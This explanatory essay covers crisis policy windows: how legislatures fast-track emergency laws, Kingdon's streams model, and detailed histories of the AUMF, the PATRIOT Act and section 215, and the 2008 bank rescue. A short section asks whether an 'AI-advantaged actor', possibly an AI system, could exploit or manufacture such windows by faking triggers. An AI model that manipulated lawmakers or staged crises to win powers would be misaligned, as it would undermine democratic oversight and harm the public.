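# Crisis policy windows: how emergencies compress political decisions into days, and whether an AI lead could exploit them

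## What a crisis policy window is

A crisis policy window is a short period after an alarming event when a large political decision can pass that could not have passed before. In the Canadian parliament just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the average government bill took more than 250 days to go from introduction to royal assent, the Crown's formal approval. On 13 March 2020, however, the House of Commons and the Senate took a bill on special spending warrants through every stage in one day. The Commons did this with a single motion that treated the bill as introduced, read, examined in committee and passed. Both figures come from *Governing at the Speed of Parliament* (Feldman and Brandstater, 2023), a study of Canadian government bills from 1994 to 2021.

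The best-known American cases are the USA PATRIOT Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the bank rescue of 2008. *Crisis Government*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a standard list of major federal laws and finds that the share responding to crises rose from less than a tenth in 1951–2000 to about a third in 2001–2020. The essay acknowledges that classifying these laws takes some judgement. It also counts slow-moving problems such as opioid addiction as crises, so the share of laws that followed one sudden event is probably smaller.

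The trigger is the event that opens a window, or a report of such an event, even a false one if people in power act on it. Decision time is the time from the trigger to the binding decision, whether that is a signed law, a decree or an order. The Canadian study instead measures from the introduction of a bill. Decision time can be longer than that measure, as when a government drafts a bill in private for three weeks after a disaster and then passes it in an afternoon. It can also be shorter, as when a bill sits in committee for two years and then passes within a week of a trigger.

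### Where the time goes in ordinary lawmaking

Canada is not unusually slow. In the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, laws agreed at the first of up to three readings took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform, took 187 days from introduction to signing, with President Obama's party in control of both chambers. *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (Hughes and Carlson, 2015) examined more than 2,200 important US bills from 1949 to 2010 and found that divided government, in which different parties hold the presidency and at least one chamber, added about 60 days. The delay disappeared when the two parties were ideologically close.

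Much of the work on a law happens before any legislator sees a bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a British government department normally starts with a discussion paper, follows it with firmer proposals and consults the public at least once. It then bids for a place in the government's programme, which usually receives about twice as many bids as it has places. A cabinet committee has to agree the policy before the government's specialist drafters can start writing. The bill then goes to Parliament, where each house debates the principle, goes through the clauses in committee, considers amendments again and takes a final vote. *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, a guide from the British think tank the Institute for Government, lists the usual gaps between these stages, which add up to roughly four weeks in the Commons and six in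 the Lords.

The American sequence is similar, but a bill can fail at more points. A member introduces a bill and the presiding officers send it to a committee, whose chair decides whether it goes further. If it does, the committee may hear witnesses before it amends the text and votes on it in a session called a markup. The full chamber then debates the bill and votes. The other chamber must pass identical text, so the two often trade amendments or appoint negotiators. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill.

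These steps catch mistakes. Feldman and Brandstater recall a British Columbia bill, presented as housekeeping, that passed quickly and accidentally ended the legal existence of a working insurance company. The legislature had to return days later to undo it. Canada's pandemic income benefit went to Parliament with no penalties for fraud, and the government later introduced a second bill to add them.

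Still, a bill that takes 250 days spends much of that time waiting rather than being examined. American committees receive far more bills than they can study, and government bills in Britain tend to take up no more than a third of the time in the Commons chamber. Some of a bill's time also goes to obstruction, or to debate that has little to do with the text. One Canadian bill contained a single provision, on the date when new electoral boundaries would take effect. It took up several sittings of the Commons and four committee meetings, then died in the Senate after senators had discussed it on eight days. A crisis can therefore save a great deal of time just by moving a bill to the front of the queue, though the examination usually shrinks as well.

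### How legislatures skip the steps

Most of the shortcuts are everyday rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the main American ones. Under "suspension of the rules", the House of Representatives debates a bill for at most 40 minutes, accepts no amendments from the floor and needs a two-thirds vote to pass it. Most bills that reach the House floor go this way, so a crisis bill stands out for its size rather than its procedure. If leaders lack two-thirds, they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, to write terms of debate for that one bill. These terms are called a rule, and a closed rule bars all floor amendments. The House debates the rule for about an hour, and a simple majority can adopt it and then pass the bill.

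The Senate is harder to hurry because a simple majority there cannot end debate on most questions. Supporters of a bill must file a motion for cloture (a limit on debate), wait two days of session, win three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, and then allow up to 30 more hours. They may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it. The Senate can pass a large bill in an afternoon only by unanimous consent, an agreement on a timetable that takes effect if no senator objects.

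In Britain the government controls most of the time in the Commons, and a majority of MPs can vote to compress every stage of a bill into a few hours. It is harder to rush a bill through the Lords. A standing order of June 1715 forbids two stages of a bill on one day unless the peers agree to set the order aside, according to the House of Lords Library's *Fast-tracking legislation*. The peers have agreed to do so in emergencies such as the aftermath of the Omagh bombing of 1998, when Parliament passed a terrorism law within two days of being recalled.

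In the most recent British example that scholars have examined closely, Parliament returned from recess on Saturday 12 April 2025 to stop the Chinese owners of British Steel from shutting down the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Commons met at eleven. At 12:05, before the bill had reached the Lords, a government whip there moved to set aside the 1715 rule, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *All 11 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 12th Apr 2025* (2025). The bill became law the same day. Ghazi reports in *Anything but Ironclad* that the government had published it less than two hours before the debates, which lasted under three hours in the Commons and under four in the Lords.

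The Act's contents matter as much as the speed of its passage. It lets a minister order a steel company to keep using its plant and, if the company disobeys, do almost anything with the plant that the company could. Disobeying is a crime, and the minister's orders need no vote in Parliament. This is a very broad form of delegation, a legislature's grant of discretion to the executive. Two peers proposed a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Others wanted compulsory reports or regular debates. None of these proposals came to a vote, because the minister in the Lords promised updates every four sitting weeks and a fuller debate by October. Ghazi objects that such promises are not binding and that even the Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a sunset clause.

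Parliaments also rush bills when there is no crisis, to correct a drafting error, answer a court ruling or clear the calendar before an election. Sometimes they do so because ministers want to be seen to act, which is how the Lords Constitution Committee classed the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, passed after a series of attacks on children. The committee argued that governments should use fast-track procedure only in exceptional circumstances (UK Parliament, *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals*, 2009). The government broadly welcomed the committee's ideas, but no general reform followed.

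### Why a window opens

Procedure explains how a bill can move quickly once legislators want it to, but not why they come to want it in a particular week. The usual explanation goes back to the American political scientist John Kingdon and his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that usually run separately. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for politicians' attention. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists develop proposals, often for years and often without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream includes the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a brief chance to join the three. Policy entrepreneurs, who spend time and money promoting a solution, join them by showing that it fits the problem of the day. The idea grew out of the 1972 "garbage can" model of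 organisations by Cohen, March and Olsen, in which people start with a solution and look for a problem about as often as the reverse.

American disaster spending is an example of the streams meeting. After the hurricanes of 2017, Congress gave the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and other public works, $15 billion, more than twice its regular budget for 2018. Justin Bogie of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that lawmakers were using disaster relief to pay for local projects that Congress had barred from ordinary budgets since 2011. If he is right, the projects were ready before the storms, and lawmakers needed only a problem to attach them to.

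Researchers who followed Kingdon call a sudden, rare and harmful event a "focusing event", and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that such events work differently at different times and in different fields. Many windows close unused because attention moves on before anyone has a workable proposal, so a crisis favours proposals that are already drafted, whatever their merits. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window may also close before there is enough evidence for the good solutions.

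The model has limits. Kingdon built it to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda of the US federal government, which is an earlier step than a binding decision. Other scholars later extended it to cover decisions and other countries. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, cites a review of more than 300 articles which found that researchers shared Kingdon's vocabulary but not always its definitions. Windows are also easier to identify after a law has passed than to predict. "Crisis policy window" is a narrower term than Kingdon's, since it requires an alarming trigger and concerns whether a large decision could pass, while a Kingdon window can also open with something as routine as a change of government.

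### Three legal routes to a fast decision

The first route is a new statute. It needs a text, majorities in the legislature and a signature, so it rarely takes less than a day and more often takes weeks, but legislators can bargain over the terms and write limits into the law. Repeal is hard in the United States because it takes another law, which a president who wants to keep the power granted by the statute can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With a sunset clause, the power lapses unless its supporters can assemble a majority again.

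A standing emergency power is authority already in law that an executive can use at once, without a new vote. Under the US disaster relief law of 1988, for example, the president declares a disaster at a governor's request. Bogie counted 28 such declarations a year under President Reagan and around 130 a year in this century. In many countries the constitution allows the government to issue decrees with the force of law, often on condition that parliament approves them later. These powers can cut decision time to hours. Lawmakers set any limits in advance, when they can only guess at the emergency, and the legislature is involved only afterwards, if at all.

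The third route is for the executive to claim inherent authority, meaning that the constitution empowers it to act even where no statute does. President Truman did this in April 1952 when he ordered the seizure of American steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him that June. The Bush administration also explored the presidency's inherent powers after the attacks of 2001, according to the R Street Institute. Claiming inherent authority is as fast as using a standing power but much less certain, because no text defines the authority's limits. Controlling its use depends on courts being willing to rule and the executive obeying them.

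The routes overlap. Britain's steel law was new legislation on the day it passed, and has since been a standing power that later ministers can use for other steel plants. A rushed statute that delegates broad powers and has no end date can therefore speed up decisions in the next crisis too.

### The AI-advantaged actor

An AI-advantaged actor is a government, company, faction or AI system with access to markedly more capable AI than those it deals with. A ministry would qualify if its models were a year ahead of anything the parliament's committee staff could use. Because the advantage is relative, two rival parties that rent the same model would have no advantage over each other, however good the model is.

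Can such an actor anticipate a window, and have its proposal drafted and its allies briefed before the trigger comes? Can it exploit an open window by producing text, arguments and answers to objections faster than anyone else can read them? Can it manufacture a window by causing or faking the trigger? In Kingdon's terms, anticipating a window is work in the stream of proposals, exploiting one is the entrepreneur's work of joining the streams, and manufacturing one means adding something to the stream of problems that would otherwise not be there.

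Whom an actor would have to persuade depends on the legal route. To get a new statute, it has to win majorities in a legislature, mostly in public, and in the US Senate it may have to persuade every member. To trigger a standing emergency power, it may have to persuade only one president or minister.

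## The USA PATRIOT Act and the surveillance powers granted after 9/11

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed two laws that gave the government large new powers. The Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), passed on 14 September, allows the president to fight those behind the attacks, and presidents still rely on it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers of search and surveillance, became law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. For years, a secret court interpreted the act's most disputed power as covering the telephone records of millions of Americans. That power lapsed in 2020.

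### Three days to an authorization for war

On 12 September, the White House sent congressional leaders a draft that would have allowed force against anyone involved in the attacks and, more broadly, "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) reconstructs what happened next mostly from press reports, because the leaders bypassed the committees and no committee wrote a report. Key legislators objected that the second part would let the president attack almost anyone, for ever, without asking Congress again, and the leaders removed it.

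On the morning of 14 September the parties discussed the final text for an hour, and the Senate passed it 98–0 before eleven. The senators had agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the following week, so any amendment by the House would have delayed passage by several days. The House debated for a few hours, rejected a motion to require a presidential report every 60 days, and passed the text 420–1 late that evening. President Bush signed it on 18 September.

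The operative part is a single sentence, so members could read it, but they could not know whom it covered. Representative John Spratt told the House that nobody knew for sure who the enemy was or who was hiding him. Congress was deciding faster than anyone could verify who was responsible, so it left that judgment to the president. The law allows force against those "he determines" to have carried out or aided the attacks, or to have harboured the culprits.

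### Forty-five days to the PATRIOT Act

The Justice Department began work on the second law on 12 September. According to O'Harrow's *No Place to Hide*, Viet Dinh, an assistant attorney general, gathered half a dozen lawyers and advisers and asked them what was wrong with existing law. On 13 September, without waiting for their answer, the Senate attached a set of measures called the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill after about half an hour of debate. A few days later, Attorney General John Ashcroft asked Congress to pass the department's package within a week.

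On 19 September the two sides exchanged drafts at the Capitol. Ashcroft's team brought 40 pages, and Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, brought 165. The drafts overlapped, but the Justice Department's went much further. Dick Armey, the conservative Republican House majority leader, was among the doubters in the room and was already talking about a sunset clause.

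After that the bill took a different path in each chamber. The House Judiciary Committee had a Republican majority, yet it refused to work from the administration's draft, according to Vermeule's *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008). It wrote its own bill, with more protection for civil liberties, and approved it unanimously. In the Senate, Leahy negotiated directly with the White House and believed on 30 September that he had a deal on the main points, but the administration withdrew from it within two days. Timothy Flanigan, who negotiated for the White House, later played this down, saying that both sides had reopened points they thought they had settled.

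Leahy and the leaders of both parties introduced a Senate bill on 4 October and skipped the committee markup. The committee had held one hearing with Ashcroft, who left after an hour and three-quarters, before everyone had asked a question. He promised to answer the remaining questions in writing. Leahy told the Senate on 25 October that he had not received any answers, according to the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). The Senate had already passed its first version, 96–1, on 11 October. Russell Feingold, the one opponent, had offered amendments even though Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, warned him that opening the bill to debate would only make it worse.

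The most criticised day was 12 October, when House leaders set aside the bill their committee had approved unanimously and brought up a replacement close to the Senate's text, under terms that barred amendments. In recordings of the debate later broadcast by the radio programme On the Media, Jerrold Nadler complained that members had had no chance to read the 187-page bill, and Peter DeFazio said his copy was still warm from the photocopier. The House passed it 337–79. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House committee, said years later that the administration had gone to Senate Democrats to weaken his committee's protections, and that he had been given no choice about the replacement.

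Congress finished the bill during a second emergency, the anthrax attacks. The House had shut down on 17 October after someone posted anthrax to Daschle's office, and legislators were queuing for nasal swabs. Years later, the FBI blamed the letters on an American government scientist. A small group of leaders met in the Speaker's office to reconcile the House and Senate versions, without the formal conference that Leahy wanted. Leahy and Armey asked for a two-year sunset clause, the administration wanted none, and they settled on four years. The House took up the final bill on 23 October under suspension of the rules and passed it the next day, 357–66. The Senate passed it 98–1 on 25 October, and Bush signed it on 26 October.

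On 12 October, even a conscientious member could have read very little of the text. By the final votes, much of it had been public for nearly two weeks, which weakens the common complaint that Congress voted without a chance to read it. But the final bill ran to 342 pages, and a good part of it consisted of instructions to insert or delete words in older statutes, which a reader could not understand without consulting those statutes. Most members therefore had to trust the few who had negotiated the bill.

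The PATRIOT Act became law six weeks after the attacks, whereas the terrorism law that followed the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 took a year, even though the Senate skipped committee review both times.

### Where the text came from

Much of the PATRIOT Act drew on ideas that predated the attacks. When Dinh asked his colleagues what the problems were, they listed complaints that had circulated in the FBI and the Justice Department for years. For example, the law let investigators trace the source and destination of telephone calls, but did not clearly let them do the same with email. Investigators could seize the tape in a home answering machine with a search warrant, but needed more than that to get messages held by a voicemail company. The Combating Terrorism Act of 13 September included requests that the FBI had made during the Clinton administration. Roving wiretaps, which follow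 a person from one telephone to another, had been proposed in the mid-1990s.

Congress had already turned down some of these ideas on civil-liberties grounds. In 1995 Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed letting the government use emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases, and the Senate killed the amendment, largely on Republican votes, including that of Ashcroft, then a senator. By 2001 the politics had shifted in favor of nearly the same proposal.

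Legislators added many provisions of their own. Leahy contributed measures for security on the Canadian border, money for FBI translators and help for victims. The rules against money laundering came from House and Senate bills. House Republicans inserted a right to sue the government for leaking wiretaps. The administration's provisions are harder to sort into old requests and new powers. O'Harrow judges that the Act went beyond what even keen supporters of the police had thought politically possible before the attacks. Two likely examples are the detention of foreigners on the attorney general's word and the power to obtain business records.

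### Business records and the "wall"

The two powers that caused the most argument both came from amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Congress passed FISA after a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, found that the FBI and CIA had spied for years on politicians, activists and Martin Luther King. The law set up a secret court that could approve surveillance of a foreign power's agents inside the United States. The government had to show the court that it was seeking foreign intelligence, but it did not have to show probable cause of a crime, which an ordinary search warrant requires.

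Before 2001, FISA let investigators obtain records from only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, car rental firms and storage facilities, and only if the records concerned a foreign power's agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits. With an order from the secret FISA court, the FBI could demand "any tangible things" from any organisation, about anyone, provided it wanted them for an authorised investigation into terrorism or spying. Recipients could not talk about the order. Librarians objected loudly because the section plainly covered lists of what people had borrowed, but it also covered the databases that companies had built during the 1990s of what their customers bought, read and watched.

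The other change, in section 218, altered a few words of FISA, which had required the government to certify that foreign intelligence was "the" purpose of its surveillance. Officials had built what they called a wall between intelligence officers and criminal investigators, because prosecutors might otherwise use the secret court to avoid the ordinary rules. The department's draft would have changed the wording to "a" purpose. Congress compromised on "a significant purpose", which still let investigators use FISA when they mainly wanted a prosecution.

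The case for the new rule was serious. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), recounts in *Skating on Stilts* that FBI agents in New York learned in August 2001 that an al-Qaeda member had entered the country, but their superiors forbade them to look for him because of the wall. Evidence that the new rule caught terrorists is thinner. Ashcroft credited it with the prosecution of six people in Portland, Oregon, but the Los Angeles Times (2003) pointed out that the case began when a deputy sheriff noticed men at target practice with automatic weapons. The rule did coincide with heavier use of the secret court. In 2003 the court issued more than 1,700 warrants, while all other American courts together approved about 1,442 wiretaps.

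### What executives asked for and what they got

Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, compared what the executive first requested with what passed for these two laws and for Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the London bombings of July 2005. He found that the executive got substantially less than it had asked for in all three cases, and used this to argue against the idea that frightened legislators give the executive whatever powers it wants. These are the main cuts.

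| Law | What the executive wanted | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUMF | Force against any future terrorism or aggression | Force against those behind the 11 September attacks and those who harboured them |
| AUMF | Authority to spend whatever the president thought necessary against terrorism | Nothing of the kind |
| AUMF | Force "in the United States" as well as abroad | No such words |
| PATRIOT Act | Indefinite detention of suspect foreigners, without judicial review | Seven days before charges or deportation proceedings, with judicial review |
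| PATRIOT Act | No sunset clause | Four years for many of the surveillance powers |
| Terrorism Act 2006 | Up to 90 days' detention before charge | Up to 28 days |
| Terrorism Act 2006 | A broad crime of glorifying terrorism | A crime only if the speaker acts intentionally or recklessly |

Vermeule argues that an emergency puts pressure on the executive too. When the White House lawyer Timothy Flanigan objected to the PATRIOT Act's sunset clause, Senate Majority Leader Tom Daschle asked whether the president would veto the bill over it, and Flanigan had to say no. In Britain, 49 Labour MPs voted against Tony Blair's proposal to detain terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge, giving him his first defeat in the Commons. Vermeule also notes that the Bush administration got nearly everything it proposed in the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which passed in calmer times, though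 he concedes that it may simply have asked for less.

The cuts are real, but a first request is a poor baseline for measuring them, because a negotiator who expects to lose something asks for too much. Vermeule recognizes this but argues that officials in a crisis tend to blurt out what they truly want. His evidence is indirect, and he later softened the claim. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Posner and Vermeule write that the administration got most of what it wanted in 2001 and received large new powers compared with the law before the attacks.

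Critics make the second comparison. In *Imbalance of Powers* (2003), the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights objected that Congress had revoked long-standing limits on surveillance with little public debate. Leahy, who voted for the bill, warned the Senate that it changed the rules for all criminal and intelligence investigations, not only those into terrorism. He also pointed out that the sunset clause did not cover some powers, including "sneak and peek" searches, in which agents enter a home and tell the owner afterwards. Even the cut to detention was less complete than the table suggests. If the government could not deport a foreigner it considered dangerous, the Act allowed it to detain him for further periods of six months. The government tried to use that power on Adham Hassoun as late as 2020, after he had served a prison sentence, but a judge refused to allow it. In Britain, the 28-day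 limit was still twice the previous one.

Comparing what the administration requested with what Congress enacted also misses any powers the executive took without asking. In December 2005, Risen and Lichtblau of the *New York Times* revealed that Bush had secretly authorised the NSA to monitor the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without warrants. The administration defended this partly by citing the AUMF. But according to Daschle, the Senate had refused, minutes before the vote, to add the words "in the United States" to that law. The official record of the debate does not mention the exchange, but if Daschle is right, the administration used its interpretation of the law to justify some of the power that the Senate had refused to grant.

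### Section 215 from renewal to lapse

Under the sunset clause, section 215 and more than a dozen other provisions would expire at the end of 2005. Congress could not agree in time, so it extended the deadline, finally to 10 March 2006, and renewed the powers the day before. Most became permanent, including the "significant purpose" test, but section 215 and roving wiretaps were set to expire in 2009. A sunset clause is meant to let legislators judge a power by its record, but they had very little evidence of how these powers had been used. According to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, the administration insisted on keeping the powers intact and released almost none of the details needed to assess them.

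Congress did tighten section 215 a little, requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Legislators had added that word as a safeguard, but that May the government used it as the legal basis for bulk collection. It persuaded the secret court that almost all American call records were relevant, because they contained traces of unknown terrorists that analysts could find only by searching the whole collection. The NSA had been gathering these records since 2001 on the president's authority alone. Now it had a court order, renewable every 90 days, for the numbers, times and lengths of calls, though not for what people said.

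The public learned of this in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published one of the orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Sensenbrenner, who had sponsored the Act, said Congress had never intended it to be used this way. Some members of Congress had been briefed about the programme but could not discuss it openly, and most voters could not object to an interpretation they had never heard of. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

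On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The court left the constitutional question open and did not stop the programme, since the section was about to expire. The Senate held a rare Sunday session on 31 May, the section's last day, with Senator Rand Paul promising to oppose any renewal, according to the privacy group EPIC. The powers lapsed that night. Two days later President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived section 215 but ended bulk collection. From that November the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order tied to a specific search term.

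In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had received under the replacement system, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold, and it soon gave the system up. Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate had passed different renewals, President Trump threatened a veto, and the chambers never agreed on a text. Except for investigations already under way, the law on business records again covered only the short list of businesses it had covered before 2001, such as hotels and car rental companies. Congress did not revive section 215 when it renewed another surveillance power in April 2024.

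The sunset clause eventually ended the power, but only after a leak, a court defeat and a dispute over another issue, more than 18 years after the Act passed. It had achieved very little at the first deadline, in 2006.

### The detention cases and the AUMF today

The AUMF had no sunset clause, so any check on it had to come from the courts or from a new law. The Supreme Court first ruled on the merits of a detention case in June 2004, nearly three years after the attacks. The military was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, without charge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* the leading opinion held that the AUMF authorised such detention, but that a citizen must have a fair chance to dispute the facts before a neutral decision-maker. The government released Hamdi after he agreed to give up his citizenship. It kept the power to detain other prisoners, but set up panels of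 military officers to review their status.

*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) concerned Osama bin Laden's driver, whom the administration planned to try before a military commission of its own design. The Court ruled that these commissions violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions, which stopped the trials. Within four months, Congress authorised new commissions in the Military Commissions Act, and one of them convicted Hamdan in 2008. He had already served most of his short sentence and was home in Yemen within months.

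That Act also barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from asking a court to review their detention. The Supreme Court struck down the bar in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). That November, a lower court applied the ruling and ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene and four other men, who had been held at Guantánamo for almost seven years. Posner and Vermeule remark that the justices ordered nobody's release and that the result was simply more legal process, which is accurate about the Supreme Court but understates the ruling's effect.

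None of these cases affected the authority to use force. Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*, cites a count that presidents had acted under the AUMF in at least 22 countries by 2021. More recent uses include strikes on the Islamic State in Nigeria, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001. In September 2001, negotiators had narrowed the text to cover only those responsible for the 9/11 attacks, but later presidents extended it by deciding who counted as their associates.

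Congress can repeal such a law. In December 2025 it ended the 1991 Gulf War authorization and the 2002 Iraq War authorization, the latter more than six years after the House first voted to repeal it, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). That month Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal the 2001 AUMF. Bomboy reported in September 2026 that the bill had made no progress in the House and that the 2001 AUMF was still in force.

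## The 2008 bank rescue law

The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act became law on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The PATRIOT Act had taken two and a half times as long. The new law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on the assets of financial companies. *Bailout tab*, in the Los Angeles Times, put that sum at 5 percent of annual US output. The House of Representatives voted the bill down, then passed a longer version four days later. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but spent most of it rescuing banks, the insurer AIG and two carmakers.

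### Why a bank run leaves only days

A bank borrows money that its depositors can withdraw at any time and lends it out for years, so it never has enough cash to repay everyone at once. Posner and Vermeule explain how a rumour can bring down a sound bank. A few nervous depositors take their money out, others see them do it and fear that nothing will be left, and the bank runs out of cash because they all withdraw too. If the doubt spreads to all banks, they stop lending to one another. A government can end a run by promising that lenders will get their money back, but it has to do so before the cash is gone.

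Deposit insurance has protected ordinary savers since the 1930s, but the run of 2008 took place among companies and investment funds. Many large firms borrow by selling commercial paper, a kind of short-term IOU. Money market funds, which people treat much like savings accounts, were important buyers of it. Swagel (2009), a senior Treasury economist at the time, reports in *The Financial Crisis* that by 19 September more than 70 percent of the commercial paper that financial companies were selling fell due within four days. Firms that borrow this way have to find new lenders every few days, so there was no time for a month of committee hearings.

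### The "break the glass" plan

Swagel had helped write a plan for such a week five months earlier. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, financed its sale to JPMorgan. Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari then wrote a memo on what to do if something worse happened. It went through more than a dozen drafts and was called "Break the Glass", after the fire alarm behind glass. In April they and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, took the memo to the Fed chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

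The memo proposed a $500 billion fund and listed four ways to strengthen the banks. The government could buy their bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans.

All four options needed a new law, and the Treasury did not ask for one. The economy was still growing, and officials could not imagine Congress handing a Treasury secretary such a fund. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all worked on the rescue at the Treasury, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials also worried that a refusal would set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. Swagel writes that Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that the crisis was imminent, and that by then it might well be too late.

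The Treasury was thus anticipating a window. Even so, when the trigger came, its request to Congress was three pages long.

### From Lehman to the second vote

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. On Tuesday the Fed lent $85 billion to AIG, which had sold guarantees to banks around the world. That week a large money market fund that held Lehman's debt admitted that its shares were worth less than the dollar each that investors had counted on. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from such funds in the two weeks to 19 September, and industrial companies called the Treasury to say they might not be able to pay their staff.

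On Thursday evening Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the economy was in grave danger and asked for authority to buy mortgage assets. On Saturday 20 September they followed with the Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). Critics called it a blank cheque, and a group of economists wrote to Congress that the plan would subsidise investors at taxpayers' expense.

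Members of Congress could see that Lehman had failed, but they could not verify the forecast that the rest of the financial system would fail too unless they acted. They had to take the word of an administration that many of them no longer trusted. Wallach (2015) writes in *Democratically accountable adhocracy* that Paulson's comparison of the crisis to a war reminded people of the case for invading Iraq.

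Negotiators reached a deal late on Saturday 27 September. In the main trade, according to a memo by the law firm Willkie (2008), Democrats gave up a proposal to let bankruptcy judges reduce mortgage debts, and Republicans got a programme to insure mortgage assets as well as buy them. The draft came out on Sunday. The Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) shows that the House took it up on Monday 29 September as an amendment to a tax bill for soldiers, volunteer firefighters and Peace Corps volunteers. The House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of the Republicans voted against their own president, whose approval rating was falling towards 26 percent. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent that day, a loss of more than $1 trillion.

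The Senate then added the rescue to a bill on insurance for mental illness that the House had already passed, because tax measures have to start in the House. The senators kept most of the rejected text, added about $150 billion in tax breaks and raised the limit on insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. They passed the bill 74–25 on 1 October. The House passed it 263–171 on Friday 3 October, and President Bush signed it at once.

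The fall in share prices probably did frighten House members, which is the usual explanation for the reversal. But shares regained much of the loss the next day, and the Senate had meanwhile added benefits that hesitant members could cite to their voters. Nobody can say how many of the 58 extra votes came from the market's fall and how many from the Senate's additions.

### What Congress changed

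The request of 20 September included only one of the memo's four options, the purchase of mortgage assets. According to Swagel, House Republicans would have balked at buying a large part of the banking system, and Democrats would not have voted for something so unpopular without Republican support. The final Act restored the other three options in some form. It set up an insurance programme, allowed the Treasury to buy almost any financial asset, and directed officials to help homeowners refinance. The table compares the request with the Act as printed in the Congressional Record (2008).

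| | Request, 20 September | Act, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Mortgage-related assets, plus any other financial instrument it judged necessary for stability, after consulting the Fed chairman and notifying Congress |
| Release of the money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion at once, $100 billion more if the president certified the need, and the last $350 billion unless a new law blocked it within 15 days |
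| Judicial review | None, by any court or agency | Courts could overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, but could halt purchases only to remedy a breach of the constitution |
| Oversight | A report to Congress within three months, then every six | A board of senior officials, continuous audits, a special inspector general and a congressional panel |
| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits, including a ban on severance deals for the top five executives where the Treasury took a large stake |
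| Return for taxpayers | No requirement | Warrants, which let the Treasury buy a company's shares later at a set price |
| Expiry | Two years | End of 2009, or up to two years if the Treasury certified the need |
| Tax breaks | None | About $150 billion |

Vermeule found that executives got less than they asked for after the attacks of 2001 and 2005. The 2008 law gave the Treasury more power over what to buy than it had requested, but less freedom in how to use that power.

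Some of the new checks were weaker than they looked. The clause barring judicial review caused the most outrage, although the ABA Journal's *Bush Bailout Plan Would Protect Treasury Secretary from Lawsuits* reported that a rival draft by Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, also barred it. The clause was replaced with wording close to that of a draft by Chris Dodd, Frank's Senate counterpart. The new wording let courts find a purchase unlawful but rarely let them stop one in time.

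The instalments gave Congress even less control. It could withhold the last $350 billion only by passing a law that could survive a veto. In January 2009 the Senate voted 52–42 against blocking the money. A week later the House voted 270–155 to block it, with no effect.

The oversight bodies could investigate and publish findings, but not give orders. Swagel recalls Treasury staff predicting that more people would work on overseeing TARP than on running it. Congress reused this oversight arrangement for its pandemic spending in 2020.

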